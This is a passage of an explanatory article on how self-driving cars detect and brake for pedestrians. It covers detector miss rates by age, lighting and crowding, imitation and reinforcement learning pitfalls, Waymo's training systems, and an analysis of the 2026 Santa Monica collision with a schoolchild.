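Neighbourhoods also differ in who is on the street. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) labelled pedestrians in four test sets by age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for one of the sets. They then tested eight detectors with designs published before 2023. In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, and every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two detectors with the fewest misses, missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. The study doesn't compare the detectors at the same number of false alarms, so its miss rates are better for comparing groups than for comparing detectors.

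Children made up only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, but the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. An earlier study summarised by Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a smaller gap, with detectors missing children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

Li and colleagues think size is a likely cause, because a child fills fewer pixels. A child 1.1 m tall looks as tall in an image as a 1.7 m adult about 1.5 times as far away. If a detector marks only people above a certain height in pixels, and first marks the adult at 45 m, it will first mark the child at 29 m. Under the earlier assumptions, a car doing 25 mph can stop for either of them, but a car doing 40 mph can stop only for the adult. A detector tuned in a business district could therefore have the most trouble outside a primary school, even if the two streets looked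 alike.

### Skin tone

The results on skin tone changed between versions of the study. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. In the revision, detectors missed light-skinned people 0.4 percentage points more often on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often by a small but statistically significant margin.

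These figures come from a single collection with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so they can't rule out a gap elsewhere. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite another study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence for a gap by skin tone is much weaker than for a gap by age.

### Darkness and reflective clothing

In the revised study by Li and colleagues, detectors missed both adults and children more often at night. The average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night. For children it rose from 41.3% to 63.2%, though only about 70 children appeared in the night pictures. The increase varied widely between detectors. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate for adults rose from 4.5% to 6.8%, while ALFNet's rose from 26.5% to 65.1%. Six of the eight detectors also missed women significantly more often than men at night, which they did not generally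 do by day.

In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, added a night track test of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in ordinary cars. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). Crash records show that automatic emergency braking reduces the pedestrian crash rate by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, as Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports.

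For its next experiment, IIHS dressed a dummy in various clothes, including reflective ones, and moved it across a track in front of three 2023 models. The cars approached at 25 mph with the crossing unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to 20 lux, the level the US government recommends, according to Safety+Health. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing. The Subaru Forester stopped in every run but one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux of light. Even then it slowed by more than 80%, according to CarExpert.

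The Forester handled nearly every combination, so the problem with reflective clothing lies in particular systems rather than in a general limit on what sensors can do. It is still a concern because road workers wear such clothing for protection.

Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark. AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four vehicles at 25 mph towards a robotic adult pedestrian. They avoided it in 60% of night runs in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

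These are tests of driver-assistance products, so their collision rates can't be applied to robotaxis. But they show that a system can work on a lit street and fail on an unlit one in the same city.

### Crowds, wheelchairs and cameras

People in a crowd often block one another from view. Cascade R-CNN missed 33.1% of the partly hidden people in EuroCity Persons (those between 20% and 65% visible) even after training on that collection, and 49.3% of them after training on CityPersons instead. A busy market street would therefore be difficult for such a detector anywhere, and more so in an unfamiliar city.

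None of these studies gives a miss rate for people using wheelchairs or pushing prams. There are reasons to expect it to be higher than average. A seated adult is closer to a child's height, and a pram hides the legs of the person behind it. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding the lower body raised miss rates most. This is only an inference, and a company could prevent the problem by deliberately collecting pictures of these pedestrians. Collections of ordinary street scenes are likely to contain few wheelchair users, so a detector could miss many of them and still have a good average score.

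Camera position matters because it changes the apparent size and angle of every person. Caltech and CityPersons were recorded with different cameras on different cars, which probably explains some of the drop in performance between them. A company that uses the same car in each city avoids this part of the problem, but could face it even on familiar streets when it introduces a vehicle with cameras in different positions.

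### From image tests to a car

A self-driving car has advantages over the detectors in these studies. It may be trained on much broader data, such as images from 15 cities rather than only Singapore, and the results from EuroCity Persons suggest that broader data can remove most of the loss in accuracy in new places. The car also records many images of each person and may have lidar.

Extra images help with momentary misses but not with persistent ones. Suppose a detector misses 10 of every 100 people in any one image of its home city. It misses eight of them for a momentary reason, such as glare, and detects them within the next few images. It fails to recognise the other two in every image. In a new city it misses 20 of every 100 people per image, eight momentarily and twelve persistently. Testing single images would show the miss rate doubling, but the number of people the car never detects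 would rise sixfold, from two to twelve. If all the extra misses were momentary instead, tracking people across images would remove nearly all of them.

These numbers are invented, and none of the studies measures the split. But unfamiliar clothing or an unfamiliar wheelchair looks the same from frame to frame, so misses caused by a new place may well be persistent. The CityTransfer result is consistent with this, because its detector lost over a third of its score even though it already combines information from successive images.

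Lidar should help most with the pedestrians that the network keeps missing, such as children and wheelchair users, because they reflect laser pulses even if the network can't classify them. Whether the car then brakes depends on how its software handles a solid moving object that it can't classify.

The image tests are therefore a better guide to which pedestrians a car will have trouble detecting than to how many it will miss. Detectors of very different designs had trouble with people who were small, partly hidden or poorly lit, and a robotaxi company would be wise to check those cases first in a new district. The results apply most directly to a car that relies on cameras alone, such as a Tesla, because it has no other kind of sensor to detect a person its network misses.

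## How the software learns when and how hard to brake

After the car detects a pedestrian and predicts her path, its software must still determine when and how hard to brake. Developers can use a fixed rule for emergencies. For ordinary driving, they train the driving policy, either on recordings of other drivers or by trial and error in simulation.

### Braking at a fixed time to collision

The simplest rule for automatic emergency braking uses the time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the car reaches an obstacle if nothing changes speed:

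TTC = d / v

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. For a pedestrian who walks straight across the road, v is the car's speed. The woman in the running example is 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), so the TTC is 2.7 seconds. The system brakes when the TTC falls below a threshold.

The stopping-distance formula gives the lowest threshold that still allows a full stop. Dividing v·t + v²/(2a) by v gives

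minimum TTC = t + v/(2a)

With the earlier figures of a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², this comes to 1.3 seconds at 25 mph and 1.9 seconds at 45 mph. A car that used a single threshold for all speeds would therefore brake too late on a fast road or needlessly early on a slow one.

The rule also depends on when the system starts to count the woman as an obstacle, because she begins 3 m to the side of the car's path. If the system ignores everyone outside the path, it doesn't react until she steps in two seconds later, when the car is less than 8 m away. After the half-second delay, the car has about 2 m left to brake, and it hits her at about 22 mph. A system that predicts where she is heading can brake at the 1.3-second threshold, while she is still about a metre outside the car's path. But it would also brake hard for people who come that close to traffic and then stop, as some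 do.

This rule needs no training and doesn't rely on knowledge of particular places, so it works the same way in unfamiliar towns as in familiar ones, provided the detector picks out the pedestrian.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets the US performance requirements that carmakers must meet for these systems. Cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). One test uses a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrects that test.

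It is uncertain when carmakers will have to comply. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. It argued that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule. The deadline for large carmakers remains September 2029 unless NHTSA adopts its proposed two-year delay. NHTSA has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it especially hard to understand when the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving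 cars.

NHTSA has also asked for data on needless braking, which can itself cause crashes. Truck drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a bend, can set off the brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The agency has been investigating some Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with nothing in the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

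### Copying other drivers

A robotaxi that did all its braking at the last moment would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to follow. If the car in the example starts to brake at once, it needs to decelerate at only about 2 m/s² to stop before it reaches the woman. Whether it should brake that early depends on how likely she is to keep walking, what is behind the car and how wet the road is. Writing rules for every combination is impractical, but human drivers make these choices routinely, and there are many recordings to learn from.

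Imitation learning uses those recordings. Each recorded moment i pairs an observation oᵢ, such as a camera image and the car's speed, with the driver's action aᵢ, meaning the steering, throttle and brake. The policy π takes the observation and computes an action of its own, using adjustable values θ. The loss is the average difference between the two actions over all N moments:

loss(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

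The function ℓ measures the difference between the driver's action and the policy's output at one moment. If the driver pressed the brake to 0.4 of its full range and the policy outputs 0.3, the absolute error is 0.1. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) uses a loss of this kind to train policies that also take a route command, such as "turn left", as input.

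A policy trained this way also copies the driver's weaknesses. Codevilla and colleagues used recordings from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which a program drove the car. The program slowed down when a pedestrian came within 15 m and stopped when one came within 5 m, so a policy could not learn from those recordings to react to a pedestrian 30 m away.

### Why hard stops barely affect the loss

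Hard braking is rare, and the loss is averaged over all frames. Suppose a driver brakes fully in one frame out of 10,000 and doesn't touch the brake in the rest. At ten frames a second, that is about one hard stop from 25 mph every four and a half hours of driving. The table compares two invented policies on this data.

| Policy | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes, correct in every other frame | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
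| Brakes fully when the driver did, but presses the pedal 1% too far in every other frame | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The policy that would run the pedestrian over has one-hundredth the absolute error of the policy that would stop for her. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes more weight, but here it only makes the two policies' scores equal.

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small policy on 3.3 hours of simulated driving. Only 2.0% of the training examples contained any braking. Since brake pressure runs from 0 to 1, a policy that never braked would have an average error of at most 0.02 across all the training examples. The policy Kieto released had a brake error of 0.017. Further training reduced the error to 0.004, but a policy that never braked would also score 0.004 if the recorded braking averaged a fifth of full pressure. So we can't tell from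 the brake error whether the policy learned to brake. The car drove for hours without a collision, but there were no other vehicles or pedestrians to brake for.

Engineers can give rare moments more weight in training. If each hard-braking frame in the invented data counts 1,000 times, the penalty for never braking rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1, which is large enough to affect training. But the policy may then start to brake hard in scenes that only resemble those frames. Extra weight also doesn't add variety. Twenty hard stops that count 1,000 times each still include only twenty pedestrians, and the detector studies found that detectors trained poorly on data with few different people.

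### Errors that build on each other

The recordings also contain only situations that the original driver got into. If the policy starts braking 0.3 seconds later than a human would, a car travelling at 25 mph will be more than 3 m closer to the woman when it starts to brake, and the recordings may not show what to do from there. If the policy then responds poorly, the car ends up in a situation even less like those in the recordings.

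Kieto cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that if the policy errs at a rate ε in situations the human driver encountered, the expected number of extra mistakes over a trip of T decisions has an upper limit that grows with T²·ε. Doubling the length of the trip can therefore quadruple the number of mistakes in the worst case. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive involves 1,200 decisions. Many policies do much better than this limit, but it explains why a low error on recordings is weak evidence of good driving.

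One remedy is to make the original driver recover from bad positions. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the driver's steering so that the car drifted, then trained the policy only on the driver's corrections. Another is to let the policy drive and ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real street it means letting an unreliable policy approach real pedestrians.

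### Braking for the wrong reason

A policy can also match the recordings closely by relying on something that merely accompanies braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on those recordings can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian. When this policy drives the car, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied.

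The dashboard car was a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested for the same mistake in simpler tasks, including steering an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy could see the previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra information needed far more training examples to perform well, or never performed well at all. In Pong, it made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves on new recordings but worse at playing the game.

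They also reproduce Wang and colleagues' result from simulated driving. Adding the car's recent path to the policy's input reduced its prediction error on new recordings from 0.989 to 0.834, but average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49 when the policy drove. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied a common form of the problem, in which the policy repeats the previous action. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. At ten frames a second, a policy that copies the driver's last action is wrong in only one of the 600 frames, when the driver sets off. If it controlled the car, the same policy would wait at the light for ever. If it were cruising towards a pedestrian, it would not brake, because the frame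 it gets wrong is the one in which the driver starts braking.

Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated robot tasks. They trained policies on pairs of successive observations, then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks the policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the squared prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the policy. The more predictable a policy was, the worse it tended to perform, and some copies of a two-legged runner called *half-cheetah* never moved at all. These robots are very different from cars, but *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) studied the same problem in the CARLA driving simulator, using Codevilla and colleagues' recordings.

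Removing the past from the policy's input would prevent this kind of copying, but a car needs the past to tell whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal values, and penalised the policy when the second network succeeded. The penalty did not apply to information that also helped to predict the next action. The researchers report large improvements across their robot tasks.

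De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could run with any combination of its inputs switched off. They then tried various combinations in the task itself and kept those that performed best. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, tens of trials were enough to find the inputs that mattered.

An engineer can test pedestrian braking in a similar way, by erasing the woman from a recorded scene and running the policy on both versions. If the planned braking barely changes, the policy was responding to something else, such as the crosswalk or the brake lights of the car in front. The engineer can also add a pedestrian to an empty street to check whether the policy brakes only where people crossed in its training data.

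A false cue matters most in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, because it can work very well in the city where the software was trained. If drivers in that city nearly always slow down at a corner where people cross, the software can learn to slow down for the corner rather than for the pedestrian. New recordings from the same city won't expose the mistake. On a similar street elsewhere with no such corner, the car might not slow down for a pedestrian.

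### Cars that would not restart

Codevilla and colleagues found that their driving policies learned a false cue in a simulator. A car that is stationary in one frame is almost always stationary in the next, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and never started again.

More data made this worse. The researchers trained policies on 10 or 100 hours of driving, all from one simulated town, and tested them in a second town with unfamiliar weather and no other traffic.

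| Training data | Trips completed | Trips that ran out of time | Traffic lights crossed on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 91% | 4% | 64% |
| 100 hours | 55% | 42% | 78% |

Some trips ran out of time without the car getting stuck. But the researchers separately counted cars that stood still for at least the last eight seconds, and those failures also became more common with more data. The extra 90 hours contained much more ordinary driving and waiting, without much more variety.

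The last column shows that the policy with more training crossed a larger share of lights on red in the new town, even though it also stopped when it should have driven. In the town where it had trained, the extra data had the opposite effect, reducing the share of lights it crossed on red from 47% to 27%.

Requiring the network to estimate the car's speed from the image made the policy rely more on visual evidence and less on the speedometer reading. This raised the completion rate in the empty new town from 66% to 90%, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, with many pedestrians and vehicles. These are small networks from 2019, trained in a single town, so the percentages don't carry over to current cars. Over-reliance on the car's own state could still affect any policy that learns from recordings in which that state predicts the driver's next action.

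The researchers also trained two copies of the same policy on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In dense traffic, one copy hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. The imitation loss has no term for collisions or needless stops, so nobody had decided how many needless stops were worth accepting to prevent a collision.

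### Trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning makes engineers state that choice. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a reward, and training adjusts it to earn more. A simple reward, invented here for illustration, might be

reward = metres driven − 10 × hard stops − 10,000 × pedestrians hit

Suppose someone is standing at the kerb and will step out in front of the car with probability p. A hard stop loses 10 points and hitting someone loses 10,000, so driving on loses 10,000 × p on average. Ignoring the small loss of distance, stopping scores higher whenever p is greater than 10/10,000, or one in 1,000. If the engineers set the penalty for hitting someone at 200 instead, stopping scores higher only when p is greater than one in 20.

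If the car passes 1,000 people who each have a one-in-100 chance of stepping out, the larger penalty makes it stop hard all 1,000 times, about 990 of them needlessly. With the smaller penalty, it never stops hard, and about ten people step out in front of it. Real policies have gentler options, such as driving more slowly before anyone is visible, which disrupts the trip less than a hard stop and leaves more room to stop.

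The term for distance matters as well. Without it, a car that never moves scores zero, which no other policy can beat.

This method addresses two weaknesses of imitation. Engineers keep hard braking from being averaged away by choosing the size of the penalty and having the simulator put a pedestrian in front of the car as often as they like. The policy also trains on the results of its own late braking, so it can learn to recover.

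The weakness of training in simulation is that simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones. Suppose they step out once in every 2,000 encounters, while real pedestrians in some district do so once in every 200. A policy trained in the simulation would drive on because it had learned a risk below the one-in-1,000 threshold, although the true risk is five times the threshold. To address this, developers can vary how the simulated road users behave or have copies of the policy drive against one another. Researchers have also used the latter technique, called self-play, to adapt policies to another city.

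Codevilla and colleagues compare the two kinds of training, though their comparison is old and imperfect. It covers trips in CARLA with a few other road users.

| Policy | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Early imitation model (CIL) | 83% | 42% |
| Model with reinforcement learning (CIRL) | 82% | 62% |
| Improved imitation model (CILRS) | 92% | 90% |

The figures are the shares of trips completed. CIRL did much better than the early imitation model in the new town and no better in the familiar one, but the improved imitation model beat both. The policies also differed in their networks and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It is even weaker evidence about braking, because this benchmark counted a trip as complete if the car reached its destination, even if it had hit something on the way.

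That is why Codevilla and colleagues designed a stricter benchmark, which ends a trip at the first serious collision. With dense traffic in the familiar town, their 10-hour policy completed 43% of trips, and 24% ended when the car hit a pedestrian. In the new town and weather, it completed only 25%, and the share that ended in a pedestrian collision fell to 14%. That drop isn't evidence of better braking for pedestrians, because collisions with vehicles ended twice as many trips as before, which gave the car fewer chances to meet a pedestrian.

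### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo uses both recordings and reinforcement learning. It says it has built three connected systems: a Driver that chooses the car's path and speed, a Simulator that generates traffic, and a Critic that grades the driving. The Driver is trained in the Simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo's description leaves out the size of these rewards and penalties, so outsiders can't work out how Waymo weighs a collision against a needless stop.

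In a separate cycle, the Critic searches recordings of real driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates a better response to the same situation and trains the Driver on it. The company tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks it again, and puts it on the road only if it passes a safety review.

This cycle is a sensible way to handle errors that build on each other, because the corrections start from situations that the car's own decisions produced. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage it has recorded with human drivers, but the driverless miles come from places where the service already runs. If a mistake appears only in a new district, the cycle can't correct it until a car makes it there or the Simulator happens to produce it.

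The Simulator has to respond to what the car does. Waymo argues that replaying a recording is insufficient because the other traffic ignores the car. Suppose the woman waited at the kerb in the original recording because the car kept going. If the new policy slows down, a real pedestrian might start to cross. In a replay, she would keep waiting, so the test would never check whether the car then stops for her. A closed-loop simulation can include her response, but its value depends on whether simulated people respond as real ones do.

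Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the Driver evaluating its own driving. But the two are not fully separate, because Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model underestimates how often people cross in the middle of a block, the Simulator may generate too few such crossings, and the Critic may fail to flag a car that approaches too fast. Waymo also uses reports from riders and local communities, which could reveal errors that all three systems share.

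On the road, the last safeguard is the layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". In the running example, holding 25 mph would bring the car to the woman's crossing point 0.7 seconds after she enters its path, so the layer should reject that plan. This calculation resembles the time-to-collision rule but uses her predicted position. Waymo describes the layer as an AI system in its own right, built partly with reinforcement learning, so it may have learned errors too.

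The layer can reject a dangerous plan only if it has information about the danger. Waymo says that the list of objects from its main model supports these checks. If the layer has no other source, it would pass a plan to drive into a pedestrian who is missing from that list. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say whether it detects people separately.

Outsiders can test some of what this section describes. IIHS and AAA have run ordinary cars at dummies on test tracks, and other researchers can repeat the CARLA experiments. The account of the Driver, Simulator, Critic and checking layer is Waymo's own and includes no error rates for any of them. The cars' behaviour on public roads is an indirect check on the whole system. Neither the training cycle nor the checking layer had stopped the construction-zone errors that led to California's freeway ban.

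## Slowing down for pedestrians who cannot yet be seen

Automatic emergency braking, a learned driving policy and Waymo's checking layer can react to a pedestrian only after the sensors detect her. Cameras and lidar need a clear line of sight. They sometimes pick up a child's feet beneath a parked car or her head through its windows, but a tall SUV can hide her completely, and a better detector would not find her any sooner. Whether the car can stop for her depends largely on how fast it is going when she appears.

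### The highest speed that still allows a stop

Call the sight gap d. It is the distance from the front of the car to the point where the child will cross, measured at the moment she comes into view. The car can stop in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest speed that meets this condition:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Suppose the sight gap is 5 m, about the length of a parked car, the delay before braking is 0.3 seconds and the car brakes at 7 m/s². The square root comes to 8.6 and a·t to 2.1, so the limit is about 6.5 m/s, or 15 mph. That delay is optimistic, and with the half-second used in earlier examples the limit falls to about 12.5 mph.

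| Sight gap | Dry road, 0.3 s delay | Dry road, 1 s delay | Wet road (4 m/s²), 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8 mph | 4 mph | 7 mph |
| 5 m | 15 mph | 9 mph | 12 mph |
| 10 m | 22 mph | 15 mph | 18 mph |
| 20 m | 33 mph | 25 mph | 26 mph |

A human driver needs closer to one second to react, so a car whose software reacts more quickly can pass a row of parked cars faster than a person could at the same risk. But even a car that braked instantly could not stop within 5 m if it were travelling faster than about 19 mph.

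### Formal rules for hidden people

Engineers can't use the formula to decide what sight gap to plan for. A child could run out one metre ahead of the car, and almost no speed would be low enough to stop in time. A driving rule therefore has to specify which hidden people the car must be able to stop for.

Engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published a well-known attempt to do this, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. It defines mathematically when a self-driving car would be to blame for a collision, and one of its principles is to take care where visibility is limited. The car has to allow for someone coming out from behind an obstruction at any speed up to a reasonable maximum. A car that follows the rules can still injure a person who comes out faster than that, and under RSS the car would not be to blame.

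A simplified calculation, in the spirit of RSS but not taken from it, shows how such an assumption becomes a speed limit. Suppose the car passes a row of parked vehicles with a gap of s metres to the side, and a hidden child runs out at w metres per second. She takes s/w seconds to reach the car's path. If the front of the car passes her crossing point sooner than that, it can't hit her, although she may run into the car's side. Anyone the front could hit must therefore appear at least v·s/w metres ahead. Using that distance as the sight gap and dividing by v gives

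v ≤ 2a × (s/w − t)

If a child runs at 3 metres per second and the side gap is 1.5 metres, the limit is 6 mph. Widening the gap to 2 metres raises the limit to 11 mph, so moving over in the lane can also improve safety. If the child walks at 1.5 metres per second instead, the limit with a 1.5-metre gap is 22 mph.

How much the car slows therefore depends heavily on the speed the engineers assume for the child. If they assume running children everywhere, the car will crawl along every street with parked cars, which passengers and other drivers are unlikely to tolerate. If they assume that everyone walks, the car may be going too fast to stop for a child who runs. Under a formal rule, the company must state its assumption, so a regulator can challenge it, but the rule doesn't determine which assumption is right. A running child is much easier to foresee outside a school at half past eight in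 the morning than on an industrial estate at midnight, so a single value for all streets will be too strict in some places or too lax in others.

### How a learned policy can become cautious

A driving policy can learn to slow down for hidden people without a written rule. Many human drivers ease off beside parked cars near a school, and a policy trained by imitation can copy them. But the recordings show the slowdown and not the reason for it, because a child who stayed behind a parked car never appeared in the sensor data. The policy has to connect the slowdown with something visible. A line of parents' cars would be a useful cue in any town, but the policy could instead learn to respond to the paint on one school's fence, which wouldn't help it anywhere else.

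In reinforcement learning, engineers can place children behind parked cars in the simulator and have some of them run into the road. The simulator must keep those children out of the policy's input until the car's sensors could detect them. Otherwise, the policy can learn to slow down only when a child is actually behind a parked car, which it couldn't know on a real street. If engineers build simulations from recorded drives, they also have to add the hidden children themselves, because the recordings leave out anyone the car never detected.

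The policy also has to balance delay against risk. Passing a 20 m line of stopped cars takes about 1.1 seconds longer at 12 mph than at 17 mph. Suppose each second of delay loses one point, hitting a child loses 10,000 as in the earlier example, and slowing down would prevent the collision. Slowing down then scores higher than staying at 17 mph if the chance of a child running out is greater than about one in 9,000. That chance may be far lower on most streets, so the policy has to identify the streets where it is higher. It could use visible signs, such as other children and a crossing guard, or a map that marks the school.

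### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old pupil who had come out from behind a stopped SUV. Two federal agencies are investigating the collision. The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from the car and a school security camera.

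The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. With nobody aboard, it turned left and drove north at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

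NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue for a stop sign. NHTSA also lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

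Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB confirms the initial speed of 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed, so the lower figure comes only from Waymo.

### What a slightly lower speed would have changed

Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Between 17 and 6 mph it falls by 17² − 6², or 253. Whatever the braking rate, a car braking equally hard from √253, or about 16 mph, would have stopped within the same distance. On these figures, approaching 1 mph slower would have prevented a 6 mph impact.

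Waymo has not published the car's delay before braking or its braking rate. The values used earlier, 0.3 seconds and 7 m/s², imply that the girl came into view about 5.9 m ahead of the car, one second before impact. The table estimates what would have happened at other speeds if she had come into view at the same distance.

| Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 16 mph | Just stops |
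| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 13 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph |

These results are only illustrative, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force and Waymo rounded its speeds. A slower car would also have been somewhere else on the street when the girl ran out. She came from the car's left and the right side of its front hit her, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her even without stopping.

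The car hit her where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (Newton, 2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, but the published figures don't establish that. If the girl appeared when the car was 5.9 m away, the car had already travelled about 6 m beyond the school zone. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at about 1 m/s².

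Judging by the table, the car would probably have stopped in time if the 15 mph zone had extended past the queue and the car had obeyed the limit. But it could have slowed down without a sign, because 25 mph was only the maximum.

### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It presents the difference as evidence that the car is safer. Waymo does not explain the model in its statement, but KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026) links the claim to a 2022 Waymo post on benchmarking.

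The benchmark Waymo introduced that year, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), simulates a driver who is sober, awake and watching the road. The driver initially expects traffic to carry on normally. When another road user does something unexpected, evidence against that expectation builds up and the driver reacts after a delay. The delay is longer if the evidence builds slowly, as when a car ahead brakes gently, and shorter if it builds quickly, as when a child suddenly runs out. Waymo based the delays on recordings of real crashes and near misses. The simulation then calculates whether the driver's evasive action prevents the collision and, if not, the car's speed on impact.

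The model therefore describes how a person reacts once a conflict has begun, not how fast a careful person would have been driving beforehand. Waymo has not published the inputs for this case, but "in this same situation" suggests that the simulated human also approached at 17 mph. The numbers are consistent with that. If both cars braked from 17 mph at 7 m/s², a human who started braking 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would have hit the girl at 14 mph.

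Approach speed matters because, under the same assumptions, a human with that slower reaction would have stopped in time from 13 mph. If its inputs are sound, Waymo's comparison shows that the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have. But an attentive person might have driven past the queue at less than 17 mph, with children about and parents dropping them off.

Victor's (2021) slides on Waymo's safety case list conflict avoidance, which means staying out of dangerous situations, separately from collision avoidance. The 14 mph figure is about collision avoidance, but NHTSA is asking mainly about conflict avoidance, because it wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

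Waymo also has a reasonable defence. Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous-vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The table supports his second point, since a car travelling at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl at about 21 mph even with the Waymo's quick reaction. The robotaxi may therefore have done better than a typical driver but worse than a careful one. Measuring how fast local drivers pass the school at drop-off time would help to show whether it did better than a typical driver.

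It is also unclear whether the software was limiting the car's speed as a precaution. The car was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, but it had recently turned left from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. In its preliminary report, the NTSB does not say whether the speed was rising or steady when the girl appeared. If the software was deliberately holding the car at 17 mph because of the queue, the precaution was slightly too small. If the car was speeding up to 25 mph, it might have hit the girl much harder had she run out a few seconds later, from behind a vehicle further up the street.

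### The federal investigations

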